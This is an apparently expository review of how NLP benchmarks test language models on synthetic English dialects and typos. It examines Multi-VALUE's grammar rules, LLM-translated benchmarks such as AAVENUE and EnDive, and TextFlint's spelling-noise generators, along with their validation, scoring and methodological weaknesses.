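The ratings are mostly one expert's judgment, because many varieties have little or no recorded text to count features in. A single entry for "Indian English" also hides much regional and social variation. Kortmann and colleagues advise readers to treat the ratings with caution.

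Of the 77 varieties, 26 are pidgins and creoles, which Ziems and colleagues excluded because they have their own vocabularies and other English speakers don't easily understand them. Multi-VALUE covers 50 of the remaining 51. The team wrote rules for 189 of the 235 features, including all 11 for complement clauses but only three of the seven for modal verbs. Some features need information that the text doesn't contain. For example, some varieties have different pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more, but an SAE sentence with "they" rarely makes the number clear. The rules cover an average of 86.6% of a variety's features, and at least 80% for every variety. The number of features per variety ranges from 29 for Sri Lankan English to 118 for urban AAE and 136 for rural AAE.

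| Area of grammar | SAE | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Who came? | Who-all came? |
| Noun phrases | This is my mother's house. | This is the house for my mother. |
| Tense and aspect | She has just sold the boat. | She's after selling the boat. |
| Modal verbs | We could do that. | We might could do that. |
| Relative clauses | the cake that John buys | the cake John buy one |
| Word order | I drive to town every Saturday. | To town every Saturday I drive. |

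### The "give passive", step by step

Like VALUE, Multi-VALUE relies on spaCy's part-of-speech tags and dependency parses. The rule for the "give passive" shows how much a single rule can rearrange. Take the sentence "John was scolded by his boss". SpaCy identifies "scolded" as the main verb and tags it as a past participle. It links "John" to the verb as a passive subject, and it links "by" to the verb as the marker of the agent, the person who does the scolding. "His boss" depends on "by". With these pieces in place, the program builds a new clause:

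1. It takes the passive subject, "John".
2. It adds "give".
3. It adds the noun phrase that follows "by", "his boss".
4. It puts the main verb in its base form, "scold", at the end.

The result is "John give his boss scold", without "was" or "by". The program doesn't change a passive that has no agent, such as "John was scolded", because there is nothing to put after "give".

eWAVE's *153 Give passive* translates the same example as "John was scolded by his boss" but notes an implication that John gave his boss reason to scold him. The SAE sentence carries no such implication. In an inference task, the hypothesis "John did something to annoy his boss" would be neutral after the SAE premise, but a Singaporean reader could reasonably say that it follows from the rewritten one. So even a rule that correctly reproduces a dialect's grammar may not be label-preserving.

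The feature is also very local. eWAVE gives it an A rating only in Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish). It lists the feature as extremely rare in Philippine English and the English of Tristan da Cunha, and as absent from 59 other varieties.

### How many features a sentence gets

Suppose a sentence has five openings, meaning places where some feature could apply, and the variety's ratings for those features are A, B, B, C and D. The expected number of features is the sum of the probabilities:

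1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.5

The expected number of features is n(A) + 0.6 n(B) + 0.3 n(C), where n(A), n(B) and n(C) are the numbers of openings for features with each rating. Five A-rated openings give five features, and five C-rated openings give 1.5. These figures are approximate because the program applies its rules in sequence, and one rule can remove the opening for another. For example, if a rule deletes "is", no later rule can change it to "ain't".

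The weights have a weak basis. Kortmann and colleagues use 1, 0.6 and 0.3 to calculate how pervasive a feature is on average across varieties, and they warn that this is only one possible choice and needs testing. The experts also didn't all draw the lines between A, B and C in the same way. Using the same numbers as probabilities for individual sentences is harder to justify. A C rating means that a feature is extremely rare, yet the program will apply it in 30% of the places it could go. In the Philippine version of a text, for example, about three in ten passives with an agent would become "give" passives. A feature rated A can be pervasive without being obligatory, but the program applies it every time.

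The program also produces an odd mixture of features if it decides each opening independently. The sentence above would then get all four possible features 10.8% of the time (1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3). People's choices tend to be correlated, since someone will use many features when speaking casually but may use almost none when writing to an employer. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the program to test question answering, therefore calls the output's resemblance to a real speaker or writer debatable.

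### What 72 annotators checked

To validate the rules, Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 speakers of ten varieties through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Applicants first took a quiz of about nine questions, judging sentences from published linguistics articles. Their answers had to fit the literature on the dialect they said they spoke. The quiz keeps out people who don't speak the dialect, but it also selects speakers whose grammar matches the kind of descriptions behind the rules, so approval rates would probably be lower among speakers in general.

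The annotators compared about 19,000 SAE sentences with their rewritten versions and marked any change that was ungrammatical in their dialect. A majority vote decided whether each change was right. Of the 92 rules judged on at least five different sentences, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, including 55 with perfect scores, and none fell below 81%.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy when a rule has few examples. A rule that is right in five sentences out of five could still plausibly have a true accuracy as low as about 50%. The other 97 rules, just over half of the total, have no score, including the "give passive".

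The annotators were also unevenly spread across dialects. Chicano English had 29, Colloquial American English 13 and Indian English 11. Appalachian and Aboriginal English had four each, and the dialects of northern England, the Ozarks and the Southeast American enclaves had three each. Urban AAE and Black South African English had one each. The design called for three annotators per sentence, and people judged only their own dialect, so a majority vote was impossible for those last two varieties. However, Urban AAE shares several features with VALUE, and speakers in Atlanta had checked VALUE's rules. No annotator represented Singapore English, so the scores for 52 of its 67 implemented features come from speakers of other varieties.

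Whole sentences did worse than single rules. On the questions that later became the gold test sets, annotators accepted 82.7% of the Chicano English transformations and only 66.1% of the Indian English ones. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a sentence contains eight independent changes and each is right 95% of the time, all eight will be right about 66% of the time. But eight changes are a lot for a short question, so some rules probably also interfere with one another. In a sample item from the annotators' task screen, "What was it called?" becomes "What-all have been it called?", where "what-all", the new tense and the word order fit together poorly.

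A rewritten sentence can be grammatical and still change the answer to a question. One rule, based on varieties that don't distinguish "he" from "she", changes "she" to "he" in a sentence about a nurse called Susan, and it has an approval rate of 97.4%. In a story with both a man and a woman, though, the same swap could change whom a question is about. Another rule turns "He's in the office" into "He's in office", which many readers would take to mean that he holds a political post. The annotators saw the SAE version beside each sentence, so they knew the intended meaning, but a model gets only the rewritten text.

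### Question answering in five varieties

Ziems and colleagues ran their main test on CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a conversational series of questions about it. A question such as "Where did she go next?" may depend on earlier answers. The program rewrote the questions and left the passages in SAE, as if a dialect speaker were searching documents in standard English. The score is F1, which here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

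The table shows results for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both trained on the original questions. Each relative drop is the drop in score divided by the SAE score, as defined earlier. The published percentages differ because Ziems and colleagues divided by the dialect score.

| Test questions | BERT | Relative drop | As published | RoBERTa | Relative drop | As published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
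| SAE | 77.2 | – | – | 81.8 | – | – |
| Chicano English | 76.6 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 81.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Appalachian English | 74.4 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 79.1 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Urban AAE | 71.2 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 76.6 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Indian English | 70.8 | 8.3% | 9.0% | 76.1 | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 61.5 | 20.3% | 25.4% | 68.8 | 15.9% | 18.9% |

The choice of denominator hardly matters for small losses, but it matters a good deal for Singapore English, where BERT's score falls by 15.7 points, from 77.2 to 61.5. That drop is 20.3% of the higher score but about a quarter of the lower one.

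Every drop except the one for Chicano English is statistically significant. On Urban AAE, BERT's score falls by 6.0 points and RoBERTa's by 5.2, whereas RoBERTa's largest drop on any GLUE task in VALUE was 2.2 points. Multi-VALUE applies many more features to AAE than VALUE does, and a model can go wrong in more ways when it has to find an answer in a passage than when it picks between two or three labels.

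The drop for Chicano English is small partly because the program altered only 21.6% of the questions, compared with 85.4% for Indian English. Averaged over only the altered questions, BERT's loss is about 2.8 points for Chicano English and 7.5 for Indian English. Chicano English is still easier, as expected for a variety close to colloquial American English, but the gap is smaller than in the overall scores.

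For each variety, Ziems and colleagues read 30 of the answers that had turned from right to wrong. When a yes/no question lost "did" or "is", the model often answered with a noun phrase, as though it no longer recognized the type of question. Mistakes also carried over to later questions that the program hadn't altered. The team suspects that missing prepositions and the use of "one" to mark a relative clause, as in the cake example above, cause much of the large drop on Singapore English. The "one" rule has no approval score, so the biggest loss in the benchmark may depend heavily on a rule that no speaker is known to have checked.

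### Semantic parsing and translation

A mismatch between a question in dialect and a passage in SAE, which share fewer constructions, could explain the CoQA results. Ziems and colleagues therefore also used Spider, a test in which a model turns a question into a database query. Spider has no passage and the database stays the same, but accuracy still fell. The largest model they tested, T5-3b, produced the exact query for 71.7% of SAE questions, 69.7% of those in Chicano English, 62.9% in Indian English and 60.7% in Singapore English. The relative drop for Singapore English is 15.3%, this time with the SAE score as the denominator. On the same basis, RoBERTa's drop on CoQA is 15.9%. Since accuracy falls this much even without a passage, the models seem to have trouble with the questions themselves.

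Performance dropped most in translation. The team translated news sentences into Chinese, German, Gujarati and Russian with two sizes of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The larger model scored 42.6 when translating SAE into German but 25.3 when translating Singapore English, a drop of 40.6%. The published averages understate the losses because they include SAE as one of six source dialects. Excluding it raises the smaller model's average drop into German from 19.5% to 23.4%.

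Changes of meaning also affect these results most directly. The reference translation is based on the original SAE sentence, but Multi-VALUE has rules that turn "I will meet him" into "I would meet him" and "one of the most radical students" into "one of the radical students". A system that faithfully translates the new wording will lose points. BLEU can't separate those losses from losses caused by failing to understand the dialect, so 40.6% is probably too high an estimate of the losses from misunderstanding.

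### Gold questions and the "lower bound"

Ziems and colleagues made gold test sets for Chicano and Indian English from CoQA's 7,983 development questions. Speakers saw only the questions that the program had altered. If a question was ungrammatical, they could write their own version or undo the faulty change. The bonus for a good rewrite was one cent, so they had little financial incentive to write their own.

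The program had altered 6,825 questions for Indian English. After editing, 5,289 of them were still altered, and the other 1,536 had gone back to plain SAE. If the 66.1% approval rate refers to whole questions, speakers accepted about 4,510 unchanged, which is some 85% of the altered questions in the gold set. For Chicano English, 1,498 of 1,726 altered questions remained. The gold sets are thus mostly program output that speakers approved, as in VALUE.

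On Chicano English, the synthetic and gold scores are almost identical. On Indian English, BERT scores 70.8 on the synthetic questions and 72.3 on the gold ones, and RoBERTa scores 76.1 and 77.7. Ziems and colleagues attribute the difference to the synthetic text, which has more dialect features than some speakers would use. They conclude that synthetic results are "a lower bound on performance" for a dialect, so a model should do at least as well with real speakers.

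A simpler explanation for the higher scores on the gold set is that it has 22.5% fewer altered questions. On synthetic Indian English, BERT lost 6.4 points with 6,825 altered questions. If each altered question lowers the score by the same amount on average, the 5,289 in the gold set should lower it by 6.4 × 5,289 / 6,825 = 5.0 points, to 72.2. BERT scored 72.3. The same calculation predicts 77.4 for RoBERTa, which scored 77.7. The calculation is rough, since errors carry over between questions and the ones that speakers rejected may have been unusually hard. Still, putting some questions back into SAE accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the questions that stayed in dialect seem to have been about as difficult as before.

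This comparison doesn't show that real Indian English is easier than the synthetic kind. Its speakers also use words that the rules never insert, such as "lakh" for a hundred thousand, and they ask about things and structure conversations in ways that edited American questions don't reproduce. Any of these differences could lower a score below the supposed bound. The relationship didn't hold in VALUE either, where RoBERTa scored slightly lower on gold AAE than on synthetic AAE. The other 48 varieties have no gold sets to compare. The synthetic scores are better read as results on a particular set of grammatical changes, and performance on real dialect could be higher or lower.

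### Training on rewritten questions

The program can also produce training data. Ziems and colleagues rewrote CoQA's training questions in each of the five varieties and trained a separate model on each version. They trained another model on a mixture, an artificial dialect that draws on the features of all the varieties. The table shows some of the results for RoBERTa.

| Trained on | SAE | Appalachian | Chicano | Singapore | Indian | Urban AAE |
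|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| The same variety as the test | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Singapore English | 81.5 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| The mixture | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 80.0 |

Training on the same variety recovers most of the loss, including 11.4 points on Singapore English, but it requires a separate model for each variety and a way to tell which one a user is writing. Training on the mixture requires neither and raises the average over the five dialects by 3.4 points. (The published gain of 2.7 again includes SAE in the average.) However, it lowers scores by 1.2 points on SAE and 1.0 on Chicano English. VALUE's model trained on both the original and the rewritten texts and lost nothing on SAE, so keeping some standard text in the training data might avoid these losses.

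Training on Singapore English improves scores on Indian English, urban AAE and Appalachian English, and lowers the SAE score by only 0.3 points. Training on any of the other four varieties does little for Singapore English. RoBERTa scores between 67.2 and 71.2 on it after such training, compared with 68.8 after training on SAE. Improving on Singapore English seems to require examples of its particular constructions, and general familiarity with non-standard grammar doesn't replace them.

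As with VALUE, the large gains are open to doubt because the same rules generated both the training and the test questions. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) shows how much such an overlap can inflate scores. Han trained a model on rule-made Korean dialect text and scored its output by counting words and endings from a list of known dialect forms. The rules could produce every form on the list, and the model appeared to gain 91.8% as much as it would have from real dialect data. When Han withheld a fifth of the forms from the rules and scored the new model on those alone, the figure dropped to 8.1%. Measures that didn't rely on the list, including how well the model understood dialect sentences, barely changed.

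Multi-VALUE scores answers rather than counting dialect forms, so the distortion should be much milder. The gold questions give a partial check. Training on synthetic Indian English raises BERT's score by 4.3 points on synthetic questions and 2.8 on gold ones, and RoBERTa's by 4.2 and 2.8. About two thirds of the gain carries over to questions that speakers approved. It is unknown how much would carry over to questions that speakers wrote themselves.

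### Adapters tested on GLUE

In 2023, researchers returned to GLUE and used Multi-VALUE to test three methods. All three use adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a trained model whose own weights stay fixed. *TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) trained an adapter on 1,000 SAE sentences and their rewritten versions to move RoBERTa's internal representation of a dialect sentence closer to that of the original. The same adapter works for every task. It raised the GLUE average from 74.7 to 77.5 for AAE and from 70.9 to 74.8 for Singapore English, but by less than half a point for Indian and Nigerian English. The average on SAE was 83.5.

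Most of this loss and recovery comes from CoLA, the grammar-judgment task. RoBERTa's CoLA score was 58.3 on SAE, 14.1 on AAE and -0.4 on Singapore English. CoLA accounts for 6.3 of the 8.8 points that the model's average score lost on AAE, and 2.2 of the 2.8 points that the adapter recovered. On the other six tasks, the average loss was 2.9 points and the adapter recovered about 0.75. Rewriting changes the grammar that CoLA's labels are based on, so much of the CoLA loss may not be a failure to understand dialect.

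On MNLI, where the labels are more reliable, Held and colleagues recorded a drop from 87.2 to 83.7 for AAE, more than four times the 0.8-point drop in VALUE. Their RoBERTa was better trained and Multi-VALUE has many more AAE rules, but the scores don't show which of these caused the larger drop.

In *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023) generated an adapter from a variety's eWAVE ratings, without any text in that variety. They trained the generator on four varieties and tested it on a fifth. Only three of the 35 combinations of task and variety improved significantly, and most of the gain on AAE again came from CoLA.

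*DADA* has a separate module for each rule and adds a layer that learns which modules to rely on for a given sentence. It raised MNLI accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 points on five varieties, with the largest gain on Singapore English, and by 0.6 points on SAE. Ordinary further training on text rewritten with all the rules did nearly as well, averaging 85.3% over the five varieties against 85.6% for *DADA*. That difference is about the size of the margin of error.

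## AAVENUE: rewriting by a language model instead of rules

Writing a rule for every dialect feature is slow, and even good rules produce errors in sentences that nobody foresaw. For *AAVENUE*, Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues (2024) therefore had a language model translate SAE into AAE. They argue that VALUE's rules depend on particular contexts and are hard to generalize. A language model can fit its wording to the whole sentence and use features that nobody has written a rule for, such as habitual "be".

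### Five tasks and three example sentences

SST-2 comes from GLUE, and the other four tasks come from SuperGLUE, its harder successor. In BoolQ, a model answers a yes/no question about a passage. In MultiRC, it has to combine information from several sentences of a passage. In COPA, it picks the more plausible of two possible causes or effects of an event. In WSC, it identifies the noun a pronoun refers to. Gupta and colleagues say they sampled 1,000 items per task, but the published accuracies for COPA and WSC are consistent with sets of 500 and 658 items.

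The translator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the instructions instead of training the model further. There were three examples:

- a sentence ending "I knew dat it was no gud asking his ass to explain"
- "Cochran pontificated windily for da camera"
- a sentence containing "I ain't go to no college"

Gupta and colleagues took these three examples from VALUE and describe them as validated by fluent speakers, but VALUE's program generated all three. "Dat", "gud" and "da" are word-list substitutions, and "his ass" comes from the "ass" rule. The speakers who validated VALUE's rules did not judge the substitutions or the "ass" rule, though they may have confirmed the sentences later, for the gold set. GPT-4o-mini's examples of AAE therefore came from the rules it was supposed to replace, and the second example shows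 only a respelling of "the".

### Who judged the translations

The team compared its translations with VALUE's for nine kinds of text, counting passages, questions and answer options separately.

| Check | Judge | Versions judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, fluency, coherence and understandability, each out of 100 | not stated | AAVENUE and VALUE | AAVENUE higher in 33 of 36 comparisons |
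| BARTScore, an automatic measure of closeness to the SAE original | a language model | AAVENUE and VALUE | AAVENUE better in 8 of 9 |
| Choice of the better translation | five language models | AAVENUE and VALUE | AAVENUE ahead in 41 of 45 |
| How well the text reflects AAE, from 1 to 10 | ten fluent speakers from the Bronx and Queens | AAVENUE only | task averages from 7.0 to 7.3 |

Some gaps are large, such as the one in understandability for film reviews, where AAVENUE scores 82.6 and VALUE scores 47.6. The exceptions include the quality of WSC texts, where VALUE leads 66.3 to 66.1. Gemini 1.5 Pro also chose VALUE's BoolQ questions more often, by 53% to 44%. On MultiRC passages, every model's preference percentages are multiples of one seventh, so they may come from only seven passages.

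The ten speakers apparently rated only AAVENUE's output, so no human ratings support the claim that it beats VALUE. Their average rating of about 7 is also hard to interpret without ratings of VALUE's output, or of sentences written by other speakers, on the same scale. They rated how well the text reflects AAE, so their ratings don't show whether the original answer is still correct.

### Scores on the two versions

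The table shows accuracy on SAE, then on AAE.

| Model | SST-2 | BoolQ | COPA | WSC | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.4 → 88.4 | 88.3 → 85.3 | 95.4 → 93.2 | 60.0 → 57.9 | 84.5 → 72.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.0 → 92.8 | 88.1 → 86.5 | 97.6 → 96.8 | 69.6 → 68.7 | 86.2 → 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 → 87.3 | 89.2 → 86.9 | 97.2 → 96.4 | 70.4 → 67.0 | 87.5 → 71.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7 → 87.1 | 89.7 → 87.3 | 91.4 → 92.0 | 48.8 → 48.5 | 84.1 → 70.7 |
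| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 → 91.4 | 89.5 → 85.9 | 97.4 → 95.8 | 51.4 → 51.2 | 85.9 → 71.9 |

Accuracy fell in 24 of the 25 comparisons. Outside MultiRC, no model lost more than 3.6 points. The two Gemini models lost almost nothing on WSC, but their accuracy on the SAE version was already near chance, so it had little room to fall.

Gupta and colleagues also report how far each model's errors on the two versions overlap. The values are mostly low, and they conclude that the errors are largely specific to one dialect, which seems to be a mistake. They call the measure intersection over union, which would be the items missed in both versions divided by the items missed in either, but the published numbers fit the items missed in both divided by all items. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini missed 9.6% of items in SAE, 11.6% in AAE and, on this reading, 8.4% in both. The intersection over union is then 8.4 /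 (9.6 + 11.6 - 8.4), or 66%, so most of its errors don't depend on the dialect.

The same figures give GPT-4o a flip rate of 23% on MultiRC, where 204 answers went from right to wrong and 42 went from wrong to right. On COPA, eight answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right, which is too few changes to distinguish the net loss from chance.

The rewritten passages may explain the MultiRC result. Their BLEU score against the SAE original, here on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.3 for 95% of MultiRC passages but only 19% of BoolQ passages. Dense dialect could lower the score that far, but so could condensing, because BLEU penalizes missing text. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a detail from a passage, no model could use the passage to answer a question about that detail, however well it understood AAE. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same passages just as heavily in SAE would help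 separate the effect of dialect from that of lost detail.

### STRAP and the case for rules

Ziems and colleagues had rejected free rewriting in 2022 because of this risk, after trying STRAP. They ran a paraphrasing model over SAE text and AAE tweets, which removes much of the style, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. STRAP can lose or change content both when it paraphrases a sentence and when it restyles the paraphrase.

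In one of the 15 printed comparisons, Jon "did not expect better reactions" from most of the town. In STRAP's version, most people in the city didn't show any better reaction. This replaces what Jon expected with what happened, which could change the answer to an inference question. STRAP also left "They will lose over $250,000" unchanged, while VALUE's program produced "They gon lose over $250,000".

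These contrasts are hand-picked and have no error rate, and GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than GPT-2. The objection still applies to GPT-4o-mini, because any system that can reword a whole sentence can also change its meaning. VALUE's rules change meanings too, but a researcher can find the faulty rule, fix it and run the program again.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* examined rules individually and traced most of the loss in several dialects to three of them: existential "it", omission of "is" or "are", and "y'all". A free translation changes grammar, vocabulary and spelling together, so it doesn't allow a rule-by-rule analysis.

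The main advantage of rewriting with a language model is fluency. Multi-VALUE's program produces "fruits that which is growing in Ben's yard are containing some Vitamin C", while GPT-4o produces "All da red fruits growin' in Ben's yard got some Vitamin C". Model rewriting is also less fragile. When researchers ran Multi-VALUE on BoolQ in five dialects, spaCy errors left more than half of the items untranslated in four of the dialects.

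### EnDive: five dialects and 12 datasets

That comparison comes from *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method to AAE and to Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Colloquial Singapore English. It used AAVENUE's five tasks and added datasets for logic, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o translated the text, given three example sentences per dialect.

The team credits the examples to eWAVE, but the prompts that Gupta and colleagues printed in an earlier version use the same three VALUE outputs for AAE. The Jamaican examples are close to standard English. One begins "The culture of the region has been unique". But GPT-4o produced "All di people dem weh live inna Lawton Park", which is Jamaican Patois, a creole. It can't have learned that from the prompt, so the translations must largely reflect patterns it learned to associate with Jamaican speech in training.

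Some other choices are closer to stereotype than to grammar. In an AAE arithmetic problem, Helen the hippo's house becomes "Helen's crib", and in a Chicano English one, "friends" become "homies". For Indian English, GPT-4o changed the price of a soda from dollars to rupees and paise. This didn't affect the answer, but the dialect didn't require it, since speakers of Indian English can also talk about dollars.

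Gupta and colleagues then removed translations that were too similar to the original, with a BLEU score of 0.7 or more. This cut 50% to 74% of the Indian English items in the three logic datasets and 84% of the AAE items in the programming test HumanEval, leaving about 26. The filter makes the benchmark harder, but it also excludes the writing of people who use a dialect lightly. BLEU doesn't distinguish dialect from other changes. "If he done gave equal numbers" is recognizably meant as AAE, but the text containing it scored 0.951 and was removed. An "Indian English" text that only moved "in the afternoon" to the front of a sentence scored 0.709 and nearly passed.

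AAVENUE and EnDive share five tasks, a dialect and the example sentences, and their translators are closely related models. Their results for GPT-4o should therefore be similar. (The EnDive scores are for answers without step-by-step reasoning.)

| Task | AAVENUE: SAE → AAE | Change | EnDive: SAE → AAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.8 → 87.3 | -1.5 | 89.9 → 90.2 | +0.3 |
| BoolQ | 89.2 → 86.9 | -2.3 | 91.1 → 89.1 | -2.0 |
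| COPA | 97.2 → 96.4 | -0.8 | 96.8 → 97.9 | +1.1 |
| WSC | 70.4 → 67.0 | -3.3 | 81.0 → 59.0 | -22.0 |
| MultiRC | 87.5 → 71.3 | -16.2 | 88.9 → 86.7 | -2.2 |

The large loss is now on WSC instead of MultiRC. AAE itself can't explain why MultiRC is hard in one benchmark and easy in the other, so the cause must be something in the translations or the test procedure.

Damaged items are a plausible cause of the lower AAE scores on WSC. For example, an item might ask what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". If a translator writes "The trophy too big for the suitcase", the pronoun is gone and the question makes no sense. Results with step-by-step reasoning give some support for this explanation. Such reasoning raises GPT-4o's AAE score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 57.3 to 85.6, so most of those translations must still contain the necessary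 information. On WSC, it raises the AAE score by only 1.6 points, to 60.5, while the SAE score rises to 88.6. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, scores 66.0 on WSC in AAE and 90.1 in SAE.

EnDive's overall averages are unreliable. The widest published gap is 12.37 points, for GPT-4o-mini on Indian English, but the rows in that model's table give a gap of only about 3 points. Five of the table's 12 rows are also identical to rows that the earlier version gave for a different model, Llama 3 8B. In the table for OpenAI's o1, the scores for the logic dataset FOLIO repeat those for WSC.

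### When a model writes and grades the test

In AAVENUE, GPT-4o-mini wrote the AAE texts, helped judge them against VALUE's and was then tested on them. A model might favor its own writing. On COPA premises, GPT-4o-mini chose its own translations 90% of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, chose them 85% of the time, and the other three judges chose them between 66% and 75% of the time. In EnDive, however, GPT-4o wrote the texts but preferred them to Multi-VALUE's slightly less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (96% versus 99% for AAE).

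Self-preference therefore can't explain the whole result, but agreement among models doesn't show that a text is good AAE, because judges with the same weakness can agree and still be wrong. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) asked language models to identify habitual "be" and multiple negation, and found that unrelated features of the text influenced their answers.

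Using a model to write the AAE text could distort the scores in either direction. The model can't use forms it doesn't know, which may make the test too easy, while any content it damages in translation makes the test too hard. There is no sign that GPT-4o-mini gained a particular advantage from writing AAVENUE, since it lost more accuracy than GPT-4-turbo on four tasks and the same amount on MultiRC. But the models may all know roughly the same version of AAE, which would make the test too easy for all of them. AAVENUE also assumes that a model can translate standard English into AAE, an ability that *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) had tested a year earlier.

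Gupta and colleagues address the objection in EnDive. They concede that GPT-4o does worse on dialect questions, but argue that writing a dialect and understanding it are different abilities, and that native speakers approved GPT-4o's translations. Speakers rated 120 sampled translations on a seven-point scale. The dialects' average ratings ranged from 6.2 to 6.5 for faithfulness and from 6.5 to 6.9 for preserving information.

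This is reasonable evidence that a typical translation is acceptable, but a translation can change an item's correct answer even when the averages are high. In one of EnDive's examples of model error, "Does he work on Mondays?" has become "He don't work on Mondays, right?" The listed answer is "no", and the benchmark marks two models wrong for saying "yes", even though "yes" is a natural way to agree that he doesn't work on Mondays.

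Speakers' ratings of finished translations also don't show which parts of their dialect GPT-4o never uses. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's translations may miss some linguistic and cultural nuances, and suggest comparing them with naturally occurring dialect.

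## TextFlint and other generators of typos and misspellings

Typos are easier to generate than dialect because a program can misspell a word without parsing the sentence or applying grammar rules. Researchers have written many typo generators, which differ mainly in where the errors come from. Some change letters at random, some replace words with common misspellings from a list, some simulate hitting the wrong key, and some reproduce error patterns from essays that people have corrected. The table shows how each method might change one short restaurant review.

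| Method | "The food was definitely worth the wait." becomes |
|---|---|
| Random letter edits | The fod was definitely wobth the wait. |
| List of common misspellings | The food was difinately worth the wait. |
| Neighboring keys | The food was definitely wirth the wait. |
| Patterns from corrected writing | The food was definitly worth a wait. |

"Wirth" is easy to explain as a typing slip, since "i" is next to "o" on the keyboard, and an unsure speller might write "difinately". Language learners often make article errors like the one in "worth a wait". "Wobth" is harder to explain. All four versions are still positive reviews, and few readers would have trouble understanding them.

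### What TextFlint does to a word

TextFlint is a toolkit from Fudan University for testing language systems. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 transformations that work on most kinds of text and 60 for particular tasks. Four of the general ones produce spelling noise. They edit the text without using the model under test, unlike an adversarial attack, which searches for a typo that makes the model fail.

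| Transformation | What the program does to a word | Default rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | replaces, swaps, inserts or deletes one letter, but never the first or last | 30% | "Ireland" → "Irland" |
| SpellingError | substitutes a misspelling from a list | 30% | "definitely" → "difinately" |
| Keyboard | replaces one character with one from a neighboring key | 20% | "word" → "worf" |
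| Ocr | replaces one character with a look-alike, as scanning software might | 20% | "food" → "f0od" |

TextFlint applies its rates to words, although the comments in its code describe them as percentages of characters. It multiplies the rate by the number of words and punctuation marks, rounds down, and changes at least one word and at most ten. It skips punctuation and very common words such as "the". The review above has seven words and a full stop, so Typos changes two words (0.3 × 8 = 2.4), chosen from at most four because it skips "the" and "was". In a 200-word passage, the ten-word limit caps the rate at 5%. The same default setting therefore changes a much larger share of the words in an SST-2 sentence than in a long reading passage, so a larger drop in performance on the short text doesn't necessarily mean that the task is more sensitive to typos.

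SpellingError can only change words on its list. TextFlint also uses the list in reverse, so it may correct "difinately" if a text already contains it. If the list pairs two real words, such as "lose" and "loose", TextFlint can turn either into the other.

TextFlint's Keyboard transformation doesn't imitate typing errors closely. Its possible replacements include the capital form of every neighboring lower-case letter, so "wIrth" is as eligible as "wirth". They also include digits and symbols. The code never applies its setting for protecting words of fewer than four letters. The transformation changes only one character per word, so it can't produce "amviguius" from "ambiguous", an example that Gui and colleagues give.

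Ocr has a similar mismatch between paper and code. Gui and colleagues illustrate it with "l1ke" and "ca+", but the table of look-alikes in TextFlint's code has no entry for a small "i" or a "t". It does pair "o" with "0" and "u", "l" with "1", and "r" with "k". The last pair would turn "worth" into "wokth". Machines that read scanned pages make these errors, so results on such errors have little bearing on text that people type.

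Other toolkits use the same names for generators that change different amounts of text. The keyboard generator in nlpaug, a library for altering training data, by default changes 30% of the words and 30% of the characters in each, so "definitely", if chosen, would get three wrong letters instead of one. A reported five-point drop on keyboard typos is therefore hard to interpret without the settings.

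### What the human ratings measured

To check their transformations, Gui and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation and task. Three native speakers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each text from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether it makes sense and a native speaker could have written it) and grammaticality (whether it follows the rules of syntax). The table gives the average ratings of the original restaurant reviews and inference items, with the change for the altered versions in brackets.

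| Transformation | Reviews: plausibility | Reviews: grammaticality | Inference: plausibility | Inference: grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.11 (-0.04) | 3.89 (-0.72) | 3.57 (+0.12) | 3.59 (-0.16) |
| SpellingError | 4.07 (-0.27) | 3.80 (-0.50) | 3.55 (+0.10) | 3.54 (+0.07) |
| Keyboard | 3.97 (+0.07) | 3.99 (-0.69) | 3.68 (-0.17) | 3.74 (-0.26) |
| Ocr | 4.12 (-0.09) | 4.15 (-1.03) | 3.59 (-0.03) | 3.71 (-0.50) |

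Grammaticality ratings fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points for the reviews, and plausibility ratings hardly changed. *TextFlint* concludes that texts with minor spelling errors are still fluent, readable and acceptable to people. That seems right, but the ratings are too noisy to support fine distinctions. Raters found misspelled inference items slightly more grammatical than clean ones, and the average ratings for unaltered reviews range from 3.80 to 4.15 even though the reviews all come from the same dataset.

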